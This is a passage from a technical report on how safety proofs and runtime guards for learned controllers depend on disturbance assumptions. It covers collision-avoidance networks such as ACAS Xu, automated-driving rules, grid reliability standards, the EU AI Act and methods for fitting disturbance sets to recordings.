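RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, a weaker goal than never being in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on a motorway, where no action can protect it from all the cars around it. Online verification has a similar limit. Pek and Althoff say that if a collision occurs, they can show that someone else broke the traffic rules.

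A blameless car can still make a collision more likely. Suppose a guarded car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² when 4 m/s² would have been enough. A driver 60 metres behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², hits it at 6.7 m/s. If the guarded car had braked at 4 m/s², the other driver would have stopped in time. RSS permits braking at 8 m/s² here because its limit for a leading car is b₂, the same deceleration that followers must allow for.

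Both methods are designed to compensate for other people's mistakes. RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The evasive manoeuvre is based on the assumption that the offender will maintain its current acceleration until it stops, so the manoeuvre is not guaranteed to work if the offender does something else. Pek and Althoff's prediction can widen the set of possible movements for a road user who has already broken a rule, which helps only after the first violation.

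IEEE 2846 is broader because its scenarios include illegal but foreseeable behaviour, such as pedestrians crossing against the signal and drivers ignoring the right of way. A regulator who adopts "all legal behaviour" as the disturbance set excludes such behaviour, and would need accident data that include collisions the car did not cause.

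## Aircraft: collision-avoidance networks and their disturbance models

Two converging aircraft cannot stop and wait as cars can, and each pilot's next manoeuvre is a disturbance for the other. The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems chooses its advice from large tables computed in advance. Researchers trained neural networks to compress these tables, so the table is the reference and the network is the approximation. The power converter's network also imitated a conventional controller, but that controller had a safety proof, whereas the optimisation that produces the ACAS X tables does not prove them safe.

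### A table too large for the aircraft

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) deals with ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Its table describes an encounter by seven quantities, including the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and the previous advisory. Each combination has a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and a thinned-out version still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics can accommodate about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The first neural network trained to approximate the table needed 2.4 megabytes.

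The best and second-best advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can change the advice. Julian and colleagues penalised errors more heavily if they favoured the wrong advisory. With this change, the network reproduced 90–94% of turning advisories, up from 72–74%. They later split the network into 45 smaller ones, which ran as fast as the table. They tested these in 10 million simulated encounters, counting a near mid-air collision when aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The probability of one was 1.45 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table.

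Averages like these can hide poor agreement in states where the aircraft must manoeuvre. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of the 45 networks that most verification researchers use in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks matched the lookup table in 92–99% of states where it gives no alert, but in only 57–70% of states where it requires a manoeuvre. A mismatch isn't always dangerous, since a strong left turn may work as well as a weak one. But the advisories are discrete, so engineers cannot treat a mismatch as a small difference in action and cover it with a disturbance allowance.

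One remedy is a runtime guard that stores the parts of the table where the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 65 megabytes for each of the five tables, one per previous advisory. They compress the tables without loss, using graphs of yes-or-no questions that merge identical branches. Each compressed table takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, so saving memory is no longer a good reason to use a network in an encounter with one other aircraft. However, the graphs store only the best advisory and not the advisories' scores, which ACAS Xu needs to combine advice about several aircraft and to average over possible positions when sensor readings are uncertain.

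The exact graphs also make it easy to check the tables themselves. Four of ten properties that earlier researchers proposed for the networks fail on at least one table. Therefore, neither agreement with the table nor a proof about single advisories is enough for a safety case.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys each advisory instantly, and an intruder (the other aircraft) that flies straight at constant speed. Starting from every possible collision, they worked backwards to see whether the networks could have led there. They rounded the state to a grid so that they only had to run the networks on a finite number of inputs. They usually found a collision in less than a minute, and confirmed it by replaying the encounter without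 the rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the network turned the drone back into the intruder's path.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, and in 150 million simulations no collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

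### Including every action the network might take

A certifier may accept a small risk of collision if it has a reliable upper limit. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) computed such a limit for an open-source system loosely based on the vertical version of ACAS X. The system has nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and a separate network for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes as input the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time until they come within 500 feet horizontally.

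The surrogate is a coarser policy that contains the network's behaviour:

1. Software divides the range of inputs into boxes, called cells. A network verifier finds every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
2. If a cell has more than one possible advisory, the software splits it, until the cells reach a minimum size. Any cell that still has several keeps them all.
3. A random model gives the probabilities of the aircraft's next movements.
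4. Working backwards from collisions, the software computes an upper limit on the collision probability for each cell, always assuming the worst advisory in the cell and the worst cell that each movement could lead to.

Suppose an advisory has three possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells reachable under each have limits of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10. The limit for this advisory is 0.005 + 0.012 + 0.020 = 0.037. If the network might also give a different advisory in the same cell, with a limit of 0.05, the cell's limit is 0.05, the larger of the two.

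The surrogate allows every action the network can take, so the limit applies directly to the network. The decision trees that imitated drone networks lacked this guarantee, so each disagreement between tree and network had to count as a collision.

The method is pessimistic because the worst cases accumulate over 40 one-second steps. Katz and colleagues reduced this pessimism by also splitting cells during the fourth step, wherever the collision limits of the possible next cells differed by more than a threshold. The table shows the effect for an intruder that is initially descending at 90 feet per second, 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally.

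| Splitting during step 4 | Cells | Limit on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Threshold 0.005, and splitting where the choice of advisory matters | 12 million | 0.0268 |

The network is the same in every row, so a high limit may only mean that the cells are too large. The full analysis, with the intruder's speed as a variable, took about 10 days on nine processor cores. If both aircraft start in level flight, the collision probability is below 0.0473, or about 1 in 21. From the worst starting point, with both aircraft descending fast and the intruder about 660 feet below, the limit is 0.0605.

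These limits are hundreds of times higher than the simulated rate for ACAS Xu, but that rate is for a different system and is averaged over many kinds of encounter. The limits Katz and colleagues report are for the worst starting state, under a deliberately pessimistic model of how aircraft respond. To estimate collisions per flight hour, an assessor would also need to know how often encounters begin in each state.

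### Bounded and random disturbances

A bounded model sets limits on disturbances, and the proof covers every sequence within those limits, however unlikely. A random model also includes how often each disturbance occurs, so a system that fails only in rare cases can still pass. Earlier studies let both aircraft follow any acceleration within a range. As that range widens, it will probably come to include a sequence of accelerations that causes a collision, and the system then fails the analysis even if that sequence is extremely improbable. Katz and colleagues chose a random model for this reason.

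In the scalar example, suppose the disturbance stays within 0.2 except at one step in a million, when it is 0.3. The guard with an allowance of 0.8 has no valid proof for a disturbance set that includes 0.3. If the disturbance is modeled as random, an engineer can calculate that the chance of meeting a disturbance of 0.3 during 40 steps is at most 40 in a million. That may be acceptable for an encounter between aircraft, which is short, but a grid controller that acts once a second would meet about 32 such disturbances a year.

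The random model must also describe how each disturbance depends on earlier ones. In the model that Katz and colleagues used, the intruder's vertical acceleration each second is −g/8, zero or g/8 with equal probability, independent of its acceleration in earlier seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An intruder in level flight that accelerates upwards at g/8 for ten seconds reaches a climb rate of about 2,400 feet per minute. This manoeuvre is ordinary, but the model gives it a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

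The same problem affects the pilot's response. The model includes a one-second delay, and after an instruction to climb or descend, the aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The model treats these errors as independent, so the chance of five wrong seconds in a row is 1 in 3,125, even though a pilot who has misheard an advisory will probably keep doing the wrong thing. The designer could add the pilot's intention to the state so that mistakes persist, but each additional variable can multiply the number of cells. A bounded model with the same accelerations would cover both the steady climb and the persistent mistake without needing their probabilities.

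### Carrying a proof over to the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a bounded model and obtains a guarantee for unlimited time. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which is a set of permitted actions for each state, and an existing proof that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. The proof is written in the logic that the KeYmaera X theorem prover uses. In the scalar example, the envelope is the condition |x + u| ≤ 0.8.

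Software turns the envelope into a formula that tests whether an action is permitted. A verifier checks that the network's action passes this test at every state in the invariant set. If the action always passes, the safety proof for the envelope also covers the network. The vancomycin study used the same kind of argument, but VerSAILLE can use envelopes that control engineers have already published, including one for ACAS X.

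The conditions in these envelopes often contain squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues replace each condition with linear bounds and run an ordinary verifier. If it reports a possible violation, they check that region against the original condition. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within each such region.

The method was applied to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", with intruders in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe states. In one example, the system has told the pilot to climb, then reverses its advice and causes a near mid-air collision six seconds later. Each analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half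 hours.

The two successful proofs do not show that the whole system is safe. They leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and once either network gives a different advisory, another network takes over, which may be one of the six that failed. The disturbance set is also very narrow, because the intruder never climbs or descends. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder change altitude, they found unsafe states even for the two networks that had passed.

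A bounded proof can still reveal weaknesses that average performance does not. In another case study, a network steered a simulated airship through random winds. It performed very well in tests, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its operating range, because an unlikely series of gusts could make it fail.

### When rounding breaks the proof

VerSAILLE's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that even a tiny rounding error can invalidate an envelope. Its simplest example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. At distance p, the robot may choose any speed v for which p − Tv ≥ 0, where T is the time until its next decision. At the wall, the only permitted speed is zero. If rounding turns zero into a very small forward speed, the robot hits the wall. Stopping earlier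 doesn't help, because the same error can recur at every step until the robot reaches the wall.

The repair has three parts:

1. Choose a limit δ on the error, and check that every state has at least one permitted action that stays safe under any error up to δ. The robot passes this check if it can also reverse, with the condition p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0.
2. Verify that the network's own action stays safe under every such error.
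3. Generate code whose rounding error provably stays within δ.

For the robot, an error limit of 0.25 allowed the software to use numbers of at most 17 bits instead of 32, which cut computing time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

A cruise-control envelope from the 2024 study failed the first check. It allowed states from which only full braking could prevent a crash, so braking even slightly less hard than commanded was unsafe. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and verified the network against it. They also re-verified the two successful collision-avoidance networks with an allowance for rounding, which took 27 and 19 minutes instead of 19 and 16. In these networks, rounding can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal, so the verifier has to show that either choice is safe in those cases.

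The error limit can also cover inaccurate actuators, and similar limits can cover sensor errors. As with the power converter, when several errors share one limit, their total must stay within it. An assessor should therefore find out which errors the limit covers, because rounding will usually be a small part of the total.

### The F-16's ground-collision guard

The best operational precedent for a guard in flight is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which protects against a human pilot's mistakes. It requires no proof about the pilot, and it intervenes late to avoid interfering with normal flying.

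According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 pilots' lives. DefenceTalk reported a forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada in which pilots lost consciousness in tight manoeuvres. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the recovery.

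This is strong evidence that a guard can work in service and that pilots will tolerate it. But a count of saves doesn't include unnecessary interventions or crashes that the system failed to prevent, and a certifier would need counts of both. The comparison with a network is also limited, because pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, whereas a learned controller may operate close to the guard's limits all the time, as the oscillator's network did.

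The F-16 guard also has an easier disturbance model, because the ground does not move. Weber reports that the same developers have built an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft and combined it with the ground-collision system. Any proof for the combined system would need a limit on what the other pilot may do.

### Approval for civil aircraft

Engineers have also applied the idea to civil drones. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog trace research from the F-16 system to guards for small drones and light aircraft. The standard, published by the standards organisation ASTM, is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). It advises applicants on the evidence to give an aviation authority when a guard constrains a complex function, an arrangement ASTM calls runtime assurance.

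The current edition (ASTM, 2021) allows the guarded function to be "unassured", meaning nobody has shown that it meets aviation development standards. It can be a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, and the manufacturer can upgrade it after certification with few changes to the approval. The guard's components must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. ASTM's list of appendices includes a ground-collision system, a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts a drone's flight control.

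The standard also sets requirements for determining the safe boundary. For collision avoidance, that boundary depends on how the other aircraft may move, so the applicant would have to choose and defend a disturbance model.

Compliance with an industry standard is not the same as approval by an authority. In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of learned functions for evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. If the remaining risk is too high, it says they should add a layer of protection, for example by monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup. This layer supplements the evidence about the network, whereas the ASTM practice lets a guard replace much of that evidence. EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

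The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is more general. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower, and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Neither the EASA guidance nor the US roadmap gives blanket approval to learned flight controllers with a guard, so an applicant would still have to agree the evidence with the authority case by case.

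## What grid, vehicle and AI rules ask for today

Aviation has an industry standard written for guards. Regulators of cars and power grids mainly expected evidence from tests, simulations and operating records, so a company that relies on a surrogate's proof has to work out how that proof fits their rules. Some of those rules are binding law, while others are voluntary standards or advice.

### Two UN instruments for automated driving

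On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, voted for two instruments on automated driving with the same technical requirements. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, but not ordinary driver assistance. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that two were needed because countries belong to different treaties. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, such as the United States and China, may turn into national rules.

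As of early December 2026, neither instrument binds carmakers. UN Regulation No. 185 is still formally a draft. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027. Twelve parties voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and three abstained, and it entered the treaty's register the same day, according to *ADS* (2026) in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules. China has told the other parties that it is preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

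*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is a binding EU law that covers automated valet parking and fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses each system.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, says that a country that cannot incorporate the global regulation must explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

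### Where a proof fits into a vehicle's safety case

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That evidence can include a proof. For example, a machine-checked proof of the safe-distance rule would support the claim that the car never hits a leading car braking at 8 m/s² or less.

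Such a proof is particularly well suited to the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that no car can meet such an absolute requirement, because sensors can be obscured and other people behave unpredictably. A safe-distance proof would make the requirement more definite by listing the behaviour that the car must handle and showing that the car handles all of it.

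However, a proof is not enough for the safety case. The rules recognise three "pillars" of testing: simulation, test track and public road. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraph under which assessors check that the three together cover enough situations to support the manufacturer's claims. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement, but the quoted text is clear. A proof is not one of the three pillars, so the manufacturer would still have to run a full test programme. The proof could help identify the most informative tests, which are those near or beyond the limits it assumes.

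The EU regulation comes closer to requiring a disturbance set. The manufacturer must explain how the design stays safe under faults, under "operational disturbances" and outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is meant for. Its examples of operational disturbances are fog, rain, shadows, sunlight and infrastructure. The same definition lists errors by other road users separately, but a surrogate's proof has to bound both. The regulation also sets parameters for some traffic scenarios, so the manufacturer does not choose every assumption.

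### Checking what other road users might do

Under the UN rules, the assessor reviews the disturbance model mainly through coverage, which measures how well the tested scenarios represent the situations the car will meet. The manufacturer must state its method, metrics and targets. The assessor may reject a safety case whose tests lack "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including those at and beyond the boundary of the operational design domain.

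Suppose a manufacturer's proof assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². An assessor could challenge that bound by asking for tests at 10 m/s², the limit in the German rule, but the UN rules provide no number to compare the bound with. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the UN rules don't specify how to quantify "reasonably foreseeable" or how many scenarios are enough.

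The guidance drafted in spring 2026 did little to fill this gap, and it cannot add obligations in any case. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposals to judge coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and compliance with traffic rules, with a footnote that none of these is sufficient alone. Under another proposal, tests should capture a "sufficiently broad range" of other road users' behaviour. A third deleted references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size when testing the system's fallback response.

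Assessors may also run their own confirmatory tests, although the global regulation lets each country decide whether to use them. One of the spring proposals allows these tests outside the operational design domain. Testing there would be valuable for a car with a guard, because it would show what happens once the proof's assumptions fail.

The rules on simulation are stricter. A late amendment to the global regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft even requests information about the qualifications of the people who work on these toolchains. However, these provisions concern simulators, so they may not cover the plant model in a proof, which is just a set of equations. A manufacturer could have to answer detailed questions about the braking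 model in its simulator but not about the same model when it is used in a proof. An assessor could easily fix this by asking the manufacturer to compare the model with track measurements in both cases.

### What the authorities learn after approval

A fleet in service encounters far more hard braking than any test programme, so its records could be the best available check on a disturbance set. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report on them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that each vehicle must also carry a data recorder. But harm triggers much of the reporting. The thresholds described by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. If a leading car brakes at 9 m/s² and nobody gets hurt, the proof's assumption has failed, but the authority may never learn of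 it.

The European Commission has suggested adding indicators that give earlier warning. In a study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it tested several on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash would rank as riskier than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). For a surrogate, a more useful indicator would be how often other road users exceed the limits in the proof. The car's sensors could measure this, but no UN rule requires it.

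The authorities may struggle to review all this material. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth set out in the global regulation. Carmakers would benefit from lighter review, but the claim is plausible. Limited review capacity would favour surrogates, because software can recheck a formal proof and leave the assessor more time for the assumptions. A manufacturer can also provide a guard's proof without disclosing the network's weights, and confidentiality is another of the industry's main objections.

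The UN rules do not distinguish between guarded and unguarded networks. The closest they come is requiring a description of the response to failures, which may include a fallback, redundancy or "diversity of systems". In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether systems that use a single network for the whole driving task need separate requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce. Any changes could take a while, as the plan for the next phase sets January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

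### Grid standards and control algorithms

In the United States, NERC writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and they become mandatory when FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. For equipment, the standards specify how a plant must perform and which events the grid must survive, whatever software is running. None of them certifies a control algorithm itself. NERC does certify people, and one standard requires certified operators in control rooms.

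Several standards nevertheless provide material for a surrogate's safety case:

| Standard | Main requirement | Use for a surrogate's proof |
|---|---|---|
| TPL-001-5.1 | Planners simulate a list of events, from the loss of one generator to the loss of two circuits on one tower | A list of disturbances |
| BAL-003-2 | Each synchronous area provides enough frequency response for a specified loss | A bound in megawatts |
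| MOD-033-2 | Planners compare their grid models with recorded behaviour | A check on the plant model |
| PRC-029-1 | Inverter-based plants stay connected during specified voltage and frequency disturbances | A legal basis for assumptions about other plants |
| PRC-012-2 | A regional coordinator reviews certain automatic schemes before they enter service | A precedent for reviewing control logic |

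A designer can take a bound in megawatts from BAL-003-2, which generally adds the two largest losses that single failures could cause in each area. For Texas, these are 1,375 megawatts each, so the state plans for a loss of 2,750. The designer can defend this figure by citing a mandatory standard, but the standard covers only loss of supply. It would not have helped anyone anticipate data centres disconnecting, which is a loss of demand.

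TPL-001-5.1 has a similar gap. It requires planners to simulate generators tripping when voltage falls too low, but doesn't explicitly mention generators tripping when voltage rises too high, which is how the Iberian cascade spread. A more general clause covers everything that automatic controls would disconnect, so a careful planner would also include overvoltage relays, but this works only if the planner knows their real settings.

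MOD-033-2 requires a useful but fairly loose check on models. At least every two years, a planner has to simulate a recorded local disturbance and compare the result with what happened. If no suitable event occurred in that time, the planner uses the next one. The planner writes its own guidelines on how large a difference is acceptable. A model could pass by reproducing a mild event and still be badly wrong about a severe one.

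Planners validate a detailed model of the grid, but the proof by Tabas and Zhang uses a linear one with fixed voltages. A safety case would also need to bound the difference between the two models, for instance with the virtual disturbances that Tabas and Zhang suggest. No NERC standard requires such a bound, because none provides for proofs.

PRC-012-2 comes closest to requiring approval of an algorithm. It applies to remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by tripping generators or disconnecting load. Before switching a scheme on, the owner must resolve any reliability problem that the coordinator finds. But the definition excludes generator controls such as governors and voltage regulators. The review therefore probably wouldn't cover a learned frequency controller inside an inverter, though it might cover a learned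 controller that disconnects load in an emergency.

In October 2023, FERC directed NERC in Order No. 901 to write standards for plants that connect through inverters, covering their performance, data, models and how planning studies include them. NERC had to submit the standards in three batches, in November of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and all of them must be in effect before 2030. The first batch included PRC-029-1 and a requirement for recording equipment. Recordings would help a regulator check both the plant model and the disturbance set, and a lack of them hampered the Iberian investigation.

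PRC-029-1 makes one of a proof's assumptions more likely to hold. If neighbouring plants must stay connected during a brief fault, a designer has better grounds for leaving their disconnection out of the disturbance set. Plants do not always comply, as happened in Spain, so a regulator would want evidence of compliance as well as the rule.

Unlike these standards, NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations only offers advice to grid operators. It creates no obligations and does not approve any tool. An operator that wanted to control frequency with a guarded network would therefore have no NERC procedure for submitting the guard's proof. The proof could support the operator's own safety case, but compliance would still depend on how the plant performs.

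### The EU AI Act and critical infrastructure

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers the learned component more directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

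The Act is unclear on whether a network that controls frequency is a safety component. Its definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover the network. However, the preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but "are not necessary in order for the system to function", and a network that runs an inverter from moment to moment is necessary. The guard fits the description much better, but a guard made of fixed formulas is probably not an AI system, so the Act would not apply to it.

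It would be risky for an operator to conclude from the preamble that neither part is covered, because a preamble helps to interpret the law but cannot override its definitions. Adding a guard does not take a network out of the high-risk category either. The exemptions cover AI that does narrow or preparatory work, such as improving the result of something a person has already done, and controlling an inverter is not work of that kind.

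If the Act does apply, a guard helps the provider comply. High-risk systems must be resilient to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and providers may meet this requirement through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. A proof could strengthen the provider's file but, as with the UN driving rules, would not replace the tests.

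For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outside body has to examine the system before it goes on the market. Authorities can demand the documentation later. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable risks, but nobody else has to check the disturbance set in advance. The Act is less strict on this point than the UN driving rules, under which an authority reviews the safety case before approval.

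Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside these provisions and remain under their own sectors' legislation. Under the Act, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors.

### Standards for a conventional supervisor around AI

Voluntary functional safety standards give the most guidance on this arrangement. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes a supervision function that keeps an AI system within safe limits, and mechanisms for switching to a backup. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 extends existing safety standards to AI components and allows measures outside the network, such as monitors, to support the safety argument.

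The older automotive standard ISO 26262 already lets a designer split one safety requirement between two components. It grades these requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. In the most uneven split of a grade D requirement, one component must meet the full grade D and the other needs only ordinary quality management. A guard could be the first component and a network the second, provided they are sufficiently independent.

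IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sets different targets for safety functions that act less than once a year and those that act more often. At the third of its four safety levels, a rarely used function may fail up to once in 1,000 demands. Zhu and colleagues' guard for the oscillator intervened nearly twice a second on average, so at that failure rate it would fail roughly every nine minutes. A guard used this often has to meet the other target, which at the same level is less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

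Those targets cover failures of the guard's equipment but not disturbances larger than the proof assumes. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers the second kind of hazard and calls for a search for situations in which a fault-free system is inadequate. Like IEEE 2846, it sets no numerical limits on what other road users may do.

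## The disturbance assumptions a regulator would have to check

The rules for cars and grids mostly let the company choose the limits assumed in a safety proof. A regulator who wants to rely on such a proof has to test those limits, which include more than the size of the largest disturbance.

The cases differ widely in what they assume. The inverter proof includes no disturbances. The grid frequency proof allows every load to take any value up to its capacity, in any order, but fixes the grid's layout and inertia. The safe-distance rule limits how hard other drivers brake and also relies on the car's own brakes. The probabilistic analysis of aircraft assumes that an intruder's acceleration each second is independent of its acceleration the second before.

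| Assumption | What the proof takes for granted | How it can fail | Evidence that would test it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No disturbance exceeds a stated limit | A car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8; a grid loses twice its reserve | Equipment ratings, conformance tests, extreme-value statistics | Grid operators, carmakers with fleets in service |
| Rate of change | The disturbance stays constant within each time step | A voltage dip begins and ends between two readings | Recordings much faster than the controller's time step | Plant owners with fault recorders |
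| Duration and repetition | A long or repeated disturbance does no more than the model predicts | An intruder climbs steadily; data centres disconnect after the third dip | Recordings of whole events, tests with repeated disturbances | Air traffic services, data-centre owners |
| Independence | Failures have separate causes | One lightning strike trips two plants; inverters share a software fault | Records of joint failures and their causes, lists of shared software | Equipment makers, accident investigators |
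| Plant-model error | The disturbance set covers everything the equations leave out | Inertia is lower than assumed; the model omits a relay | Comparison of predicted and measured states, checks of relay settings | The designer, and owners of neighbouring plants |
| Measurement error and delay | Readings are accurate and recent to within a stated limit | The network, guard and fallback share a faulty sensor | Comparison with a separate sensor, tests with added delay | The controller's manufacturer |
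| Actuator power | The fallback can deliver the whole action it calls for | Batteries are empty; tyres are worn or the road is wet | Regular tests at full power, logs of battery charge | The operator or vehicle owner |
| Influence on surroundings | The controller's actions do not make disturbances worse | Other drivers move into the gap that a cautious car leaves | Introduction in stages, with new measurements at each stage | The operator, its neighbours, insurers |

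Some proofs do not need every row. A proof that covers any sequence of disturbances up to 0.2 needs no separate assumption about how long the disturbances last or whether they share a cause, provided the model includes everything the disturbances can set off. A proof that models disturbances as random does need evidence on both.

If the assumption in the last row is false, the evidence for all the others may be unreliable. Braking records come mostly from traffic among human drivers and may not describe the traffic around a car that keeps a 79-metre gap. On a grid, a controller that holds the frequency closer to its limit may trigger relays that never acted under the old controller.

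### Fitting a disturbance set to recordings

Conformance testing is a search for the smallest disturbance set with which the plant model can reproduce recorded behaviour. In the scalar example x' = x + u + d, the disturbance can be calculated from two successive readings, x and x', and the action u between them, as d = x' − x − u. If the values over five steps are −0.05, 0.12, 0.03, −0.16 and 0.08, the smallest symmetric set that contains them is |d| ≤ 0.16. The main US standard for validating grid models lets planners decide how large a mismatch between the model and recorded behaviour to accept. Conformance testing instead includes that mismatch in the disturbance set, so the proof has to account for it.

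With several state variables, the set can be a box that contains every one-step prediction error. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) fitted such a box for a quadrotor flying in ground effect, the change in lift close to the ground. Almost all of the error appeared in the vertical velocity, where ground effect acts. The shape of the set can therefore help engineers identify what their equations leave out.

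Sensor errors make the fit ambiguous, because the value of −0.16 could be a real disturbance or two sensor errors of 0.08 in opposite directions, one at each reading. If the designer attributes it to sensor error and assumes there are no disturbances, a runtime guard can allow measured values of |x + u| up to 0.92. But if the disturbance was real, that guard lets the state reach 1.08. A second, independent sensor would distinguish the two cases.

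*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) turns the search into a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The program finds the width of the permitted range for each disturbance or sensor error, and the values within those ranges that would reproduce each recording, while minimising the spread of the model's predictions. The method also works for nonlinear plants, with an extra allowance for the error of approximating them by linear equations.

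The fit also depends on what counts as reproducing a recording, and Lützow and colleagues compare three definitions:

- **Reachset conformance** requires each measured output to lie within the range that the model predicts for that moment.
- **Trace conformance** requires a single run of the model to match all the outputs in a recording.
- **Simulation conformance** requires a single run to match the internal states as well, so engineers have to measure the whole state.

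Suppose a model allows one push at the start, after which a pendulum's next two readings are either both a or both −a. A recording of a followed by −a passes the reachset test, because each value is possible at each reading, but no run of the model produces that sequence. A reachset test is enough for a claim that an output never exceeds a limit. If the order of events matters, as with equipment that counts voltage dips, the assessor should ask for a trace test. A proof based on an invariant set concerns the state, so it needs simulation conformance.

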